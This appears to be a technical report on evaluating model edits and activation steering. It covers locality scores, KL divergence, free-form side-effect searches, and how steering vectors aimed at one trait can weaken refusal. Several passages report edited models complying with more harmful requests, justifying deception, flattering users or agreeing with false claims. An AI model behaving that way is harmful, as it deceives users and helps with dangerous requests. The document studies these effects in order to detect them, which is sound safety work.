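Testing prompts at several distances from the training data takes a lot of work, because someone has to write the prompts and a judge has to score every answer on every trait. Researchers who edit facts avoid much of this work by calculating locality scores directly from the model's answers or probabilities on unrelated inputs. The company could do the same with its advice model, without a rubric. But some of these scores miss serious damage even for fact edits, and using them for value edits raises further problems.

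### How the scores work

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the usual scores with an edit about a man named Watts Humphrey. The model places him at the Illinois Institute of Technology, and the edit makes it answer "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" instead. The model's answer about Mike, who also works at the Illinois Institute of Technology, should stay the same.

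**Agreement with a reference answer** compares the edited model's answers to unrelated questions with the answers in a dataset:

score = share of questions q for which f*(q) = y

Here f*(q) is the edited model's answer and y is the reference answer. If the model places Mike at the "Illinois Institute of Technology", the answer counts as correct, but "IIT" counts as wrong. A more lenient version feeds the model the reference answer one token at a time and counts how often it ranks the correct next token first. If each word is one token and the model gets only "Illinois" wrong, it still scores 75%.

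**Preference for the old answer** uses neighboring prompts, which have the same correct answer as the edited fact had before the edit:

score = share of neighboring prompts q for which P*(old answer | q) > P*(new answer | q)

P* is the probability under the edited model. Suppose that before the edit, the model gave Mike's real employer a probability of 0.60 and the Massachusetts institute 0.01. If the edit changes these to 0.05 and 0.04, the prompt still passes, although the correct answer has lost most of its probability to answers that the score doesn't measure.

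**KL divergence** compares the probabilities of every possible next token w before and after the edit:

KL = Σ P(w | q) × ln(P(w | q) / P*(w | q))

It is zero if no probability changed, and it has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

**Top-k overlap** compares the k most probable next tokens before the edit, S, with the k most probable ones after it, S*:

overlap = (number of tokens in both S and S*) / k

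If four of the five most probable first words of the answer about Mike are still in the top five after the edit, the top-5 overlap is 80%.

KL divergence and top-k overlap compare the edited model with the original, so neither depends on a list of correct answers.

### A change that leaves the top answer the same

Suppose a student asks the advice model to forge a counselor's signature, and the reply can begin with either "No" or "Sure". The edit lowers the probability of "No" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.1 to 0.4. "No" is still more probable, so a researcher who checks only the top answer would record perfect locality. But chatbots usually sample from these probabilities, so four times as many students would get help with the forgery.

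KL divergence does register the change:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 - 0.139 ≈ 0.23 nats

Top-k overlap does not hold up, because it changes only when a token enters or leaves the top k, however much probability moves among the tokens that stay there. If the two most likely tokens are the same and in the same order before and after the edit, the overlap is 100% for both k = 1 and k = 2, even if their probabilities have changed.

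KL divergence also depends on which model's probabilities come first. Putting the edited model's first gives 0.31 nats for the same change, so a developer who reports KL has to state the direction.

### What happens when the protection gets weaker

Many methods for editing facts include a penalty, or regularizer, that limits changes to other knowledge. Liu and colleagues tested locality scores by varying the strength of this penalty. A good score should get steadily worse as the penalty weakens. They used MEMIT, a version of ROME that spreads many edits over several layers, to make 2,000 edits at once to Llama-3-8B-Instruct at each of five penalty strengths, the strongest 10,000 times the weakest.

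| Score | Unedited model | Strongest penalty | Usual penalty | Weakest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement with reference answers | 21.3% | 22.2% | 23.4% | 23.0% |
| Preference for the old answer | 89.3% | 89.7% | 87.7% | 87.1% |
| Top-1 overlap | 100% | 95.4% | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.015 | 0.431 | 0.552 |

The preference score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, while top-1 overlap fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. The most probable next token had changed on about a quarter of the prompts, but a developer who saw only the preference score would think the edits had done almost no harm. Exact agreement even rose slightly after the edits.

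The preference score ranked the penalty strengths in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect), so its main fault here was that it changed so little. It changed more in the other two models Liu and colleagues tested, falling from 85.5% to 68.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 77.8% to 68.4% in GPT2-XL.

A more basic flaw in reference answers is that they often differ from the model's answers before the edit. Liu and colleagues tested the unedited Llama model on 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a common dataset for testing edits, and used another model to compare its answers with the reference answers. Only 33% matched, compared with 51% in the dataset behind the table above. If a model didn't give the reference answer before an edit, its failure to give that answer afterward isn't evidence of damage.

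Even on the ZsRE questions where the model's answer matched the reference in substance, the model reproduced the exact wording only 0.5% of the time. The lenient, token-by-token version is too generous, and it hardly depended on whether the model knew the answer. The unedited model scored 40.6% on the questions where its answers matched the references and 37.6% on those where they didn't. Much of that score probably comes from words that follow naturally from the ones before, as "Technology" follows "Institute of".

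This score can rise even when edits damage the model. On ZsRE, it rose from 38.5% in the unedited model to 42.9% with the weakest penalty, while top-1 overlap dropped to 29.4%. The edits may have taught the model to answer in the dataset's short style. Liu and colleagues compared ten editing methods on this dataset, and the method with the best token-by-token score, AdaEdit, kept the same top token on only 13.8% of prompts.

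They also checked whether each score ranked the ten methods similarly on the two datasets. The average rank correlation was 0.10 for the older scores and 0.82 for KL divergence and top-k overlap. The 0.10 makes the older scores look worse than they are, because it averages two correlations and only one of them compares the same score on both datasets. The other, -0.09, compares the preference score on one dataset with token-by-token agreement on the other, and two different measures could easily rank the methods differently. The same-score correlation, for exact agreement, is 0.28, which is still poor.

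The newer scores have limits that matter more for advice than for facts. Liu and colleagues calculated them only from the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer. The scores could therefore miss an edit that changes which college the advice model recommends to the student if its reply begins with "This" both before and after the edit.

The test of the scores is also somewhat circular. The penalty limits how much an edit disturbs the model's internal processing of other prompts, and that disturbance tends to change the output probabilities, so KL divergence and top-k overlap were likely to change with the penalty. The experiment is good evidence that the scores detect disturbance, but not that they detect the kinds that would matter to users. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty's strength doesn't fully determine how much other knowledge survives.

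### Earlier warnings about locality

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) found a serious gap in the standard locality tests. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, they edited a GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome. After any mention of the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The standard tests missed these side effects, which the paper calls "loud facts", because their neighboring prompts didn't mention the edited subject.

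Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore put a statement of the edited fact in front of every neighboring prompt. For GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, the preference score fell from 0.76 to 0.14. The unedited model's score also fell, from 0.78 to 0.52, so the added sentence alone accounts for less than half of the drop. MEMIT scored best on the plain prompts, but a restricted form of fine-tuning scored best on the new ones. They also proposed using KL divergence, because the Louvre edit had made related words such as "Vatican" more probable, and a comparison of "Paris" with "Rome" can't detect that.

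The company can copy the method by starting a conversation with a letter about design college and the model's reply to it, then having the same user make a dangerous request. It should give the unedited model the same conversation, since the letter might affect that model too.

A year later, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found that a single edit could ruin a model without lowering its locality score. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Microsoft instead of Apple as the maker of a product called Motion. The locality score was a perfect 1, but the model's accuracy fell from 71% to 55% on a test of physical common sense, on which guessing would score 50%. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, had a locality score of 0 but left the test result at 71%.

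Yang and colleagues explain that locality tests sample too few questions and require only short completions, which use little of what a language model can do. Averages over many edits also hide the few that cause a collapse. They recommend checking perplexity instead:

perplexity = exp(-average of ln P(token))

Perplexity here is averaged over the tokens of ordinary human text, whereas the steering experiments averaged over the model's own answers. The Motion edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 68 to 6,275, while the Vanderbilt edit left it at 68. Even 50 sentences were enough to screen thousands of edits. Perplexity is therefore a good way to detect a broken model, but an edit could make a model much less honest without making it worse at predicting ordinary text.

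Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* that common datasets don't include a check of the model's answers before the edit. Before any editing, Llama2-7B correctly answered 37% to 61% of the questions in three such datasets. They measured locality by how often the model's answer stayed the same after the edit, whether or not it was right. This avoids the problem with reference answers, but it can't detect the shift from 0.9 to 0.6 in the forgery example if the model always gives its most probable answer. For long advice, exact comparison is too sensitive, because it counts a harmless change of wording as a new answer.

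### Why the scores fail on moral judgments

In 2024, Ripa and Davies tried to measure locality for edits of moral judgments in GPT-2 XL. Each edit had ten neighboring prompts about other actions for which the original judgment should still hold. They first used their software's standard score, which checks whether the edited model's output on these prompts matches the original model's. Every editing method got the same score, so the score could not distinguish them.

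They replaced it with the average absolute change in the probability of the judgment:

score = average of |P*(y | q) - P(y | q)|

This was near zero for every method (0 to 0.0027), including LoRA, which had carried the new judgment over to reworded versions of the edited action 86% of the time.

Low scores look like excellent locality, but they may be low because there was little probability to lose. If the model gives the word "dishonesty" a probability of 0.002 after a neighboring prompt, an edit that reduced that probability to zero would change the score by only 0.002.

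A separate check by Ripa and Davies fits this explanation. They measured how much more probable the original judgment was than the new one in the unedited model. The difference was largest for edits based on utilitarianism, small for those based on rules and duties, and close to zero for care ethics and virtue ethics. The locality scores largely follow the same order. The method with the largest changes scored 0.0074 for utilitarianism, 0.0029 for duties, 0.0005 for virtue ethics and zero for care ethics. The company should first confirm that its unedited model gives the expected answer with a substantial probability, and drop prompts where it doesn't.

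A larger problem is deciding which prompts count as neighbors. One edit in the dataset changes the judgment of stealing from a store from "criminal activity" to "social rebellion". Its neighbors include prompts about tax evasion, smuggling and illegal downloading, and any change in the model's answers to them counts as damage. But someone who regards shoplifting as social rebellion could reasonably take the same view of illegal downloading, because a judgment about shoplifting rests on reasons, such as respect for property, that also apply to other acts. Factual edits like the one to Watts Humphrey's workplace are different, since where he works has no bearing on where Mike works.

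If an athlete changes teams, facts that depend on the team have to change too, but the athlete's nationality doesn't. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored these two kinds of related facts separately for five editing methods. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed with the edit did so, and 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. A single score for all related facts would have combined the correct changes with the damage.

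Logic usually settles which neighbors of an edited fact should change, but the company has to decide which neighbors of an edited value should. Its list of predictions already contains most of those decisions. The company should sort its prompts by that list and calculate locality only on prompts where every relevant trait is listed under "should stay". That excludes a letter from someone whose parents oppose her marriage. It also excludes one from a student who wants to switch to design and stop taking a prescribed medicine, because only half of the reply should change.

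### KL divergence shows how much changed, not what

Even with well-chosen prompts, KL divergence can't tell the company what kind of change occurred. Suppose the model can respond to a dangerous request by refusing, helping or asking what the user intends:

| | Refuses | Helps | Asks about intent | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Edit A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
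| Edit B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

Edit A triples the share of users who get dangerous help, and Edit B leaves that share the same. Both have the same KL divergence because the formula uses only the probabilities of the answers, not their meaning. For the same reason, an edit that made the model open with "Hi" instead of "Hello" could have a much higher KL divergence than either.

A very small KL divergence is more informative. By a mathematical result called Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of outcomes can't have changed by more than

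√(KL/2)

In the forgery example, the inequality limits the change to √(0.23/2), or about 0.34, and the real change was 0.30. The company could use the inequality to prove that refusal stayed within its equivalence margin. To guarantee a change of no more than one percentage point, the KL divergence would have to be 0.0002 or less.

Few edits would meet the standard. For a whole answer, the company must add up the KL divergence at every token, averaged over answers that the original model writes. At just 0.001 nats per token, a 100-token answer totals 0.1 nats, which allows a change of up to 22 percentage points. The actual change could be far smaller, but the company can't show that from KL divergence alone. The detector-triggered edit in *Scalpel and Brush* could meet the standard because it changes nothing when the detector stays off.

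For most edits, KL divergence is useful mainly for finding prompts to examine more closely. The company can rank its "should stay" prompts by KL divergence and have people read the two models' answers to the top 50. It should also calculate KL divergence for its random control edits, since a figure such as 0.12 is hard to interpret without a comparison.

### Comparing free-form answers

People can read 50 pairs of answers but not 50,000. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated the reading and added a test of whether the differences are real. Their method doesn't need a list of traits, so it can find changes that nobody thought to measure. It works as follows:

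1. Sort a large set of prompts into groups by topic, and have both the original and the edited model answer every prompt freely under the same settings.
2. Set aside some of the prompts in each group for testing.
3. Show a language model about 20 answers from each of the two models, taken from the remaining prompts in one group, and ask it to describe how they differ.
4. Give that description to a second language model, along with one answer at a time from the prompts set aside. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
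5. Keep the description only if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.
6. Summarize the themes that recur in the surviving descriptions.

The fourth step discards any description that doesn't help another model recognize new answers, because a language model can always produce a plausible difference between two sets of texts. Adarsh and colleagues asked a judge what changed without this check.

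### How well the comparison finds changes

Pope and colleagues first planted known changes by instructing a Gemini model to answer as someone with one of 36 characteristics, such as an interest in music or a belief in Hinduism. They compared it with the same model without the instruction, and looked for each characteristic only in answers to prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one surviving description identified the planted characteristic, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced such a description.

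Two of the characteristics, willingness to defer to authorities and willingness to defer to experts, are close to the trait the advice company wants to reduce. The first appeared in the descriptions from 69% of the groups and the second in 50%. Opposition to LGBTQ rights appeared in only 10%, probably because the model rarely expressed it even when told to. Instructions like these are strong, so the test doesn't show that the method would find a slight loss of caution.

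They then applied the method to a real edit of Llama3-8B, using ROME to change ten facts. On prompts about 135 attitudes and dispositions, an average of 41 of the 135 proposed differences passed the test. About 37 of 50 passed on sentence-completion prompts about people, professions and beliefs, and about 13 of 15 on questions about common misconceptions. The edited model drifted into unrelated remarks about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, which fits the edits, since one of them changed the answer to Tirana, the Albanian capital. It also tended to treat ordinary statements as items in a psychological test. More worryingly, according to the summary, it was more willing to justify harm or deception.

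Conventional measures missed most of this. When Pope and colleagues measured only the probability that the model would say yes or no to the attitude statements, it changed by about 0.015 on average. The usual locality score averaged 0.803 across the same ten edits, and five of them scored perfectly. That average indicates some damage to neighboring facts, but not a change in the model's attitude to deception.

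The differences were often slight. For the 41 that passed, the scores ranked a randomly chosen answer from the original model above one from the edited model about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On prompts from other groups, this fell to 57%.

A surviving description may also be partly false. If it mentions both Albania and a greater acceptance of deception, the second model might recognize the answers from the references to Albania alone. The company would have to split such a description into separate claims and test each one.

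The number of surviving descriptions also isn't a count of side effects, because several can describe the same change in different words and the number depends on which model does the scoring. Averaged over the three sets of prompts, 29 descriptions survived for the ROME edit with the Qwen model that Pope and colleagues mainly used for scoring, compared with 14 with a Gemini model and 17 with GPT-5-nano. By all three models' scores, the ROME edit changed behavior less than training a model on another model's reasoning did, and more than an attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter.

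The Harry Potter case also shows that finding no differences on one kind of prompt doesn't rule them out on another. None of the 135 proposed differences passed on the attitude prompts, but about 10 of 50 passed on the sentence-completion prompts, where the model gave more blank or wrong answers.

For the advice model, most early descriptions would probably describe the edited version as more focused on what the user wants. Pope and colleagues address this repetition by periodically telling the first language model which themes it has already covered and asking for others. The company could add its declared changes to that list from the start. It should also compare the unedited model with the company's random control edits and with a second run of itself, where almost nothing should pass.

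The method costs about $0.10 in model fees for each proposed difference in the ROME edit, so the company can run it on all its trial edits.

### A verdict on each score

A very small KL divergence is the only score that can replace the separate tests of each trait, but several others are worth calculating because they take little compute or detect something those tests would miss.

| Score | Verdict for a value edit |
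|---|---|
| Agreement with a reference answer | Reject it. It mixes the edit's effects with errors and differences in wording that were there before. |
| Preference for the old answer | Use it only to check whether one particular new judgment has displaced an old one on other prompts. A high score isn't evidence that nothing else changed. |
| Share of unchanged answers | Use it for multiple-choice questions, along with the probabilities. It is too crude for written advice. |
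| Absolute change in one answer's probability | Use it only where the original model gave that answer a substantial probability. |
| KL divergence | Keep it for finding prompts to inspect and for comparing the edit with controls. Calculate it over whole answers. A very small value can prove stability, but a larger one doesn't show harm. |
| Top-k overlap | Treat it as a supplement to KL divergence that is easier to interpret. It can stay at 100% while refusals become much less likely. |
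| Perplexity on ordinary text | Run it on every edit as an alarm for a broken model. It says almost nothing about values. |
| Comparison of free-form answers | Use it to find changes missing from the list of traits. Finding none is weak evidence unless the prompts are varied and the method has detected a small planted change. |

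## Why separate directions inside the model do not show separate behavior

Locality scores compare a model's outputs before and after an edit. A company that uses activation steering cannot replace this with a comparison of its steering vectors, because separate vectors do not show separate behavior. Even if its vector for self-direction is at right angles to its vector for refusal, steering self-direction could still change refusal.

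*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that its vectors for language, conciseness and jailbreaking (getting around a model's refusals) were nearly at right angles. It links this to its finding that such vectors can be added "without one overwriting the other". The study also tested the vectors in combination. Without that test, the angles would be much weaker evidence that the behaviors are separate.

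### Cosine similarity and orthogonalization

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and -1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers. The refusal direction is r = (0, 1), and the company's self-direction vector is v = (4, -3). Their dot product is -3 and their lengths are 1 and 5, so the cosine is -0.6. Adding v would push the activations away from refusal.

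Orthogonalization subtracts the part of v that lies along r:

v - (v · r) r = (4, -3) + 3 × (0, 1) = (4, 0)

The new vector is at right angles to r. It changes only the first number, so refusal would stay the same if it depended only on the second number at this layer.

### What later layers do to the vector

Refusal depends on how the later layers combine both numbers. Suppose they turn (x, y) into (x + 0.25y, y - 0.5x), where the first result controls self-direction and the second controls refusal. The corrected vector (4, 0) becomes (4, -2), so refusal still falls by 2. The original vector would have lowered it by 5, so orthogonalization reduced the side effect but didn't remove it.

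The same example shows that side effects can depend on which trait the company steers. Adding (0, 4) to strengthen refusal produces (1, 4), which raises self-direction, whereas steering self-direction lowered refusal. The cosine between the two vectors is zero in both cases.

Behavior also doesn't change in proportion to these numbers. If the model refuses whenever the second result is above 5, and that result falls by 2, the model still refuses a blatant request whose result falls from 12 to 10. But it complies with a borderline request whose result falls from 6 to 4.

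Experiments on real models confirm that right angles don't guarantee independence. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues found that intervening on one of two orthogonal refusal directions changed how strongly the other appeared elsewhere in the network. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), the direction that best controlled whether a model called a tool was nearly at right angles to the activations it acted on. Overlap doesn't guarantee an effect either. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports vectors for one model that had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 but no effect on its behavior.

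A cosine near zero is also common by chance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a common size for these models, typically have a cosine of about ±0.016.

### Personality traits after orthogonalization

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested orthogonalization on the Big Five personality traits. They steered two models toward and away from each trait, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers on all five traits from 1 to 5. They then repeated the experiment with vectors that they had adjusted to be exactly at right angles. The table averages their results over the five steered traits, ignoring whether scores rose or fell:

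| Model | Vectors | Change in the steered trait | Largest change in another trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | At right angles | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Mistral 8B | Original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Mistral 8B | At right angles | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Even with no overlap left between the trait vectors, steering one trait changed some other trait about as much as the targeted one. The text also became less fluent. For openness in Llama, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering raised the trait and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when it lowered the trait. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), an earlier study from the same group, suggests that the shared parts of the vectors help the model write coherently.

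Some of the spillover may come from the judge. Steering toward openness, for example, raised agreeableness scores and lowered neuroticism scores. A halo effect in the judge would produce the same pattern if the answers just made a better impression.

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a 2025 workshop study of three model families, provides similar evidence. Removing the overlap between its trait vectors barely changed behavior. Before that step, the vectors for the Big Five and for the Myers-Briggs personality types were already nearly orthogonal, while those for a less systematic list of traits overlapped more. Bhandari and colleagues had found substantial overlap between Big Five vectors, so the angle between two traits' vectors seems to depend partly on how researchers build them.

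Spillover can also come from associations that the model has learned. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about a fictional character, Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The model showed neither behavior afterward. But when it was instructed only to explain science in Ducky's style, it discouraged friendships in 45% of answers to questions that tested for this. The same instructions had no such effect on a model without the extra training. Activation steering could also make the trained model discourage friendships. Because the association is in the model's weights, the company can't count on removing it by adjusting a steering vector.

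### How well similarity predicts side effects

Ong and colleagues tested the argument on many more pairs in their study of 67 behaviors. They used the similarity between steering vectors to predict the side effects of behaviors they had left out of the fit. Plain cosine similarity explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variation in the three models. The best of several variants explained 23%, but the best variant differed between models, and identifying it required measuring the side effects first.

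*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) found that similarity between directions only modestly predicted the side effects measured for seven behaviors in four models.

Trait A is as similar to trait B as B is to A, so no similarity measure can predict the cases described earlier in which two traits' side effects on each other have opposite signs (18% to 26% of pairs). The opposite signs were not just noise, because when Ong and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts in half at random, both effects kept their signs in both halves for at least 95% of these pairs.

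### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues then built a forecast that treats the steered behavior and the measured behavior differently. They used about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers per model to learn two things. One was a map W, which estimates how a change at the steered layer will look a few layers later. The other was a probe for each behavior, which is a direction that predicts the judge's score from the activations at that later layer. The forecast for steering behavior i and measuring behavior j is

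predicted effect = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

where vᵢ is the steering vector and rⱼ is the probe. In the two-number example, W turns (4, 0) into (4, -2), and the probe for refusal is (0, 1), so the forecast is a fall of 2.

For the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. However, plain cosine similarity was right in 66% to 75% of the cases it flagged, and the difference could be chance. The forecast is more clearly better at ranking all of a behavior's side effects, and it also works for behaviors that have no reliable steering vector.

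The forecast misses too many large side effects to replace a test. The tenth of cases it flagged contained only 18% to 23% of the largest side effects, and flagging half of all cases would still have missed about a third of them. Averaging how much each behavior had changed when the researchers steered other behaviors was simpler and found more of the largest effects. The company can calculate such averages from its trial edits.

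### Different vectors with the same effect on the target

The angle between the self-direction vector and the refusal vector may not be well defined, because many different vectors can have the same effect on a trait. For example, if a behavior depends only on the sum of two activations, adding (4, 0) has the same effect as adding (0, 4), although the two vectors are at right angles.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalize this point. For small changes, the effect of a steering vector v on the model's output scores is approximately Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to the activations. If some other vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

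J(v + v₀) = Jv

and nobody can tell v from v + v₀ by looking at the outputs. One limit of the argument is that J changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

In one study, researchers used different methods to build two vectors for each of five traits in two models. The cosine similarity between the vectors in each pair ranged from -0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores under the two vectors never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. This comparison doesn't show how much either vector changed the trait, so some pairs could have matched because neither vector had much effect.

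Vectors that produce similar scores on the target trait can still affect the model differently overall. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random orthogonal vector to the original one, the trait scores usually changed little, but the model's next-token scores shifted by 54% to 105% as much as they had under the original steering. Two vectors could therefore raise self-direction equally but have quite different side effects. The company can choose between them, but it has to test each one to find out which is more selective.

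### The disagreement over refusal

Researchers disagree about whether a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicts a loss of safety. Li and colleagues report that it does. Their audit found that steering could make models comply with more harmful requests, and that compliance rose when vectors pointed away from refusal and fell when they pointed toward it. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's overlap with refusal and its effect on the refusal score.

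| | Li and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, with 3 to 32 billion parameters | Three, with 4 to 12 billion parameters |
| Vectors per model | 9, such as sycophancy and self-awareness | 46 to 51, mostly habits of answering |
| Prompts | 100 harmful requests, with and without simple attacks | 96 prompts, of which 16 were borderline |
| Outcome | Share of harmful requests that the model answered | Judge's score for strictness of refusal |
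| Correlation expected if overlap protects refusal | Negative | Positive |
| Correlation found | -0.78 to -0.99 in 17 of 18 combinations of model and prompt type, 0.15 in the other | -0.22, -0.13 and -0.11 |

Both studies included a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The difference in prompts may explain more of it. Li and colleagues used requests that a safe model should refuse, and their attacks made some of those refusals fragile. Ong and colleagues averaged over mostly harmless prompts, which can hide a loss of refusal.

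The vectors differ too. Li and colleagues say theirs fall into two groups, one aligned with refusal and one opposed to it. With nine vectors per model, the contrast between these groups can produce a very high correlation even if small differences in overlap mean little.

Ong and colleagues' confidence intervals exclude positive correlations above a limit that ranges from 0.06 to 0.19, depending on the model, but they don't establish that the correlation is zero.

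*Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports that overlap with refusal helped explain how steering single personality traits affected safety in a Llama model, but it describes this explanation as specific to that model.

These findings are compatible if the company reads them as answers to different questions. A vector that points strongly away from refusal is a warning that the edit may weaken refusal, particularly for harmful requests. But an edit could still weaken refusal when its vector has little overlap with the refusal direction, so a cosine near zero isn't evidence that the edit is safe.

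The audit's attempted repair supports this reading. When Li and colleagues removed the overlap with refusal from their vectors, the average change in harmful compliance shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. That average includes vectors that had little overlap to remove, so the repair may have worked better for the others. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, and that later layers can recreate the part they removed.

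### Using internal evidence to choose tests

Comparing vectors takes far less computing than generating and judging thousands of answers, so the company can do it for every trait on its list and many more. If a cosine or a forecast suggests that the edit will reduce health warnings, the company should write more health prompts before the final test. If the vector points away from refusal, the company should add harmful requests with simple attacks. It should still run the full test on traits that the internal evidence predicts will not change.

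The company should calculate these figures under the system prompt it plans to use. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona the model is told to adopt, so an angle measured under the default assistant persona may not hold when the model acts as a career counselor.

A large overlap can also reveal a problem with the contrasting examples. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends orthogonalizing vectors but acknowledges that interference remains. For warmth and sycophancy, it suggests that some examples meant to show only one trait may have expressed both. The company could reread its examples and replace any in which the adviser who respects the student's wishes also omits a warning.

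In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, the directions for changing a model's self-description were separate from those for changing its risky choices. The researchers followed up this geometric finding by removing each set of directions from the other and steering again, and 92% to 97% of the effect on choices remained. The company can test self-direction and refusal the same way, by removing the overlap, applying the new vector, and measuring both traits again.

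## Judging a published claim that an edit was selective

Suppose a clinic wants to use the company's edited advice model and receives a report claiming that only self-direction changed. The clinic can't rerun the edit, so it has to judge from the published results how much of that claim to believe. It can grade the evidence on a rising scale:

| Grade | What the report shows | What a reader can conclude |
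|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target score moved | The edit changed one score, on prompts like those tested |
| 2 | It moved on several kinds of measure | The edit changed the trait, not just one test of it |
| 3 | It moved more than other traits did | The target changed most, but side effects may still be large enough to matter |
| 4 | The other traits stayed within a margin fixed beforehand | The edit was selective with respect to the traits on the list |
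| 5 | An open-ended search found nothing further | Any other change was too small or too rare for that search to find |

A claim earns a grade only if it also meets the requirements for every lower grade. Without this rule, edit Z, which changed little except a questionnaire score, could earn the fourth grade. For the fourth grade, traits that the makers expected to change may do so, but only within the limits set for them.

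The grades also assume that the measures can distinguish the traits and that the people who made the edit ruled out damage and broad loosening. Without those checks, a report can show that scores changed but not why.

Many of the studies described so far reach only the early steps of this scale. For example, the moral edits in *CounterMoral* often failed when the wording changed, and the study of steering around Schwartz's circle measured each value in only one way.

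### A strong case: agreement and flattery

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most careful evidence for selective steering. It studies three behaviors that are easy to confuse. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim, such as that 18 - 12 is 5, even though it can produce the correct answer. In genuine agreement, it repeats a true claim. In sycophantic praise, it flatters the user, for instance by calling a mathematics professor brilliant for asking about a simple subtraction.

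The questions covered arithmetic and simple facts. The researchers independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the model's response contained praise. They kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so that ignorance wouldn't count as sycophancy. They then built a steering vector for each behavior at each layer, steered one layer at a time, and measured all three behaviors on new questions.

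A layer passed if it met two conditions:

- target change ≥ 3 percentage points
- target change / max(1 point, largest change in another behavior) ≥ 3

The one-point floor prevents a tiny side effect from producing a very large ratio. It also makes the first condition redundant, because a ratio of 3 already requires a target change of at least 3 points.

The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over all layers, and the share of layers that passed:

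| Model | Steered behavior | Change in target | Largest change in another behavior | Share of layers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 0.11 |
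| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 0.63 |

In all three models, every behavior had some layers where steering was selective by this rule, but in seven of the nine cases most layers failed. Many probably failed because steering there had very little effect, since in the largest model effects first appeared around layer 20. A developer who picks the best layer from such results should test it again on new prompts, because the best of many layers will have ranked first partly by luck.

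The Llama results for praise show the rule's main weakness. They have the highest pass rate in the table but also the largest average side effect, almost 8 points. With a target change of 38.8 points, the rule would allow another behavior to change by up to 12.9 points. That edit would have failed a fixed margin of two points, however much it changed praise.

The rule also covers only two non-target behaviors at a time. An edit could pass while making the model refuse fewer dangerous requests or drop its warnings, because the study didn't measure either. The researchers used randomly labeled examples as a baseline for detecting the behaviors, but they didn't compare their steering with random directions.

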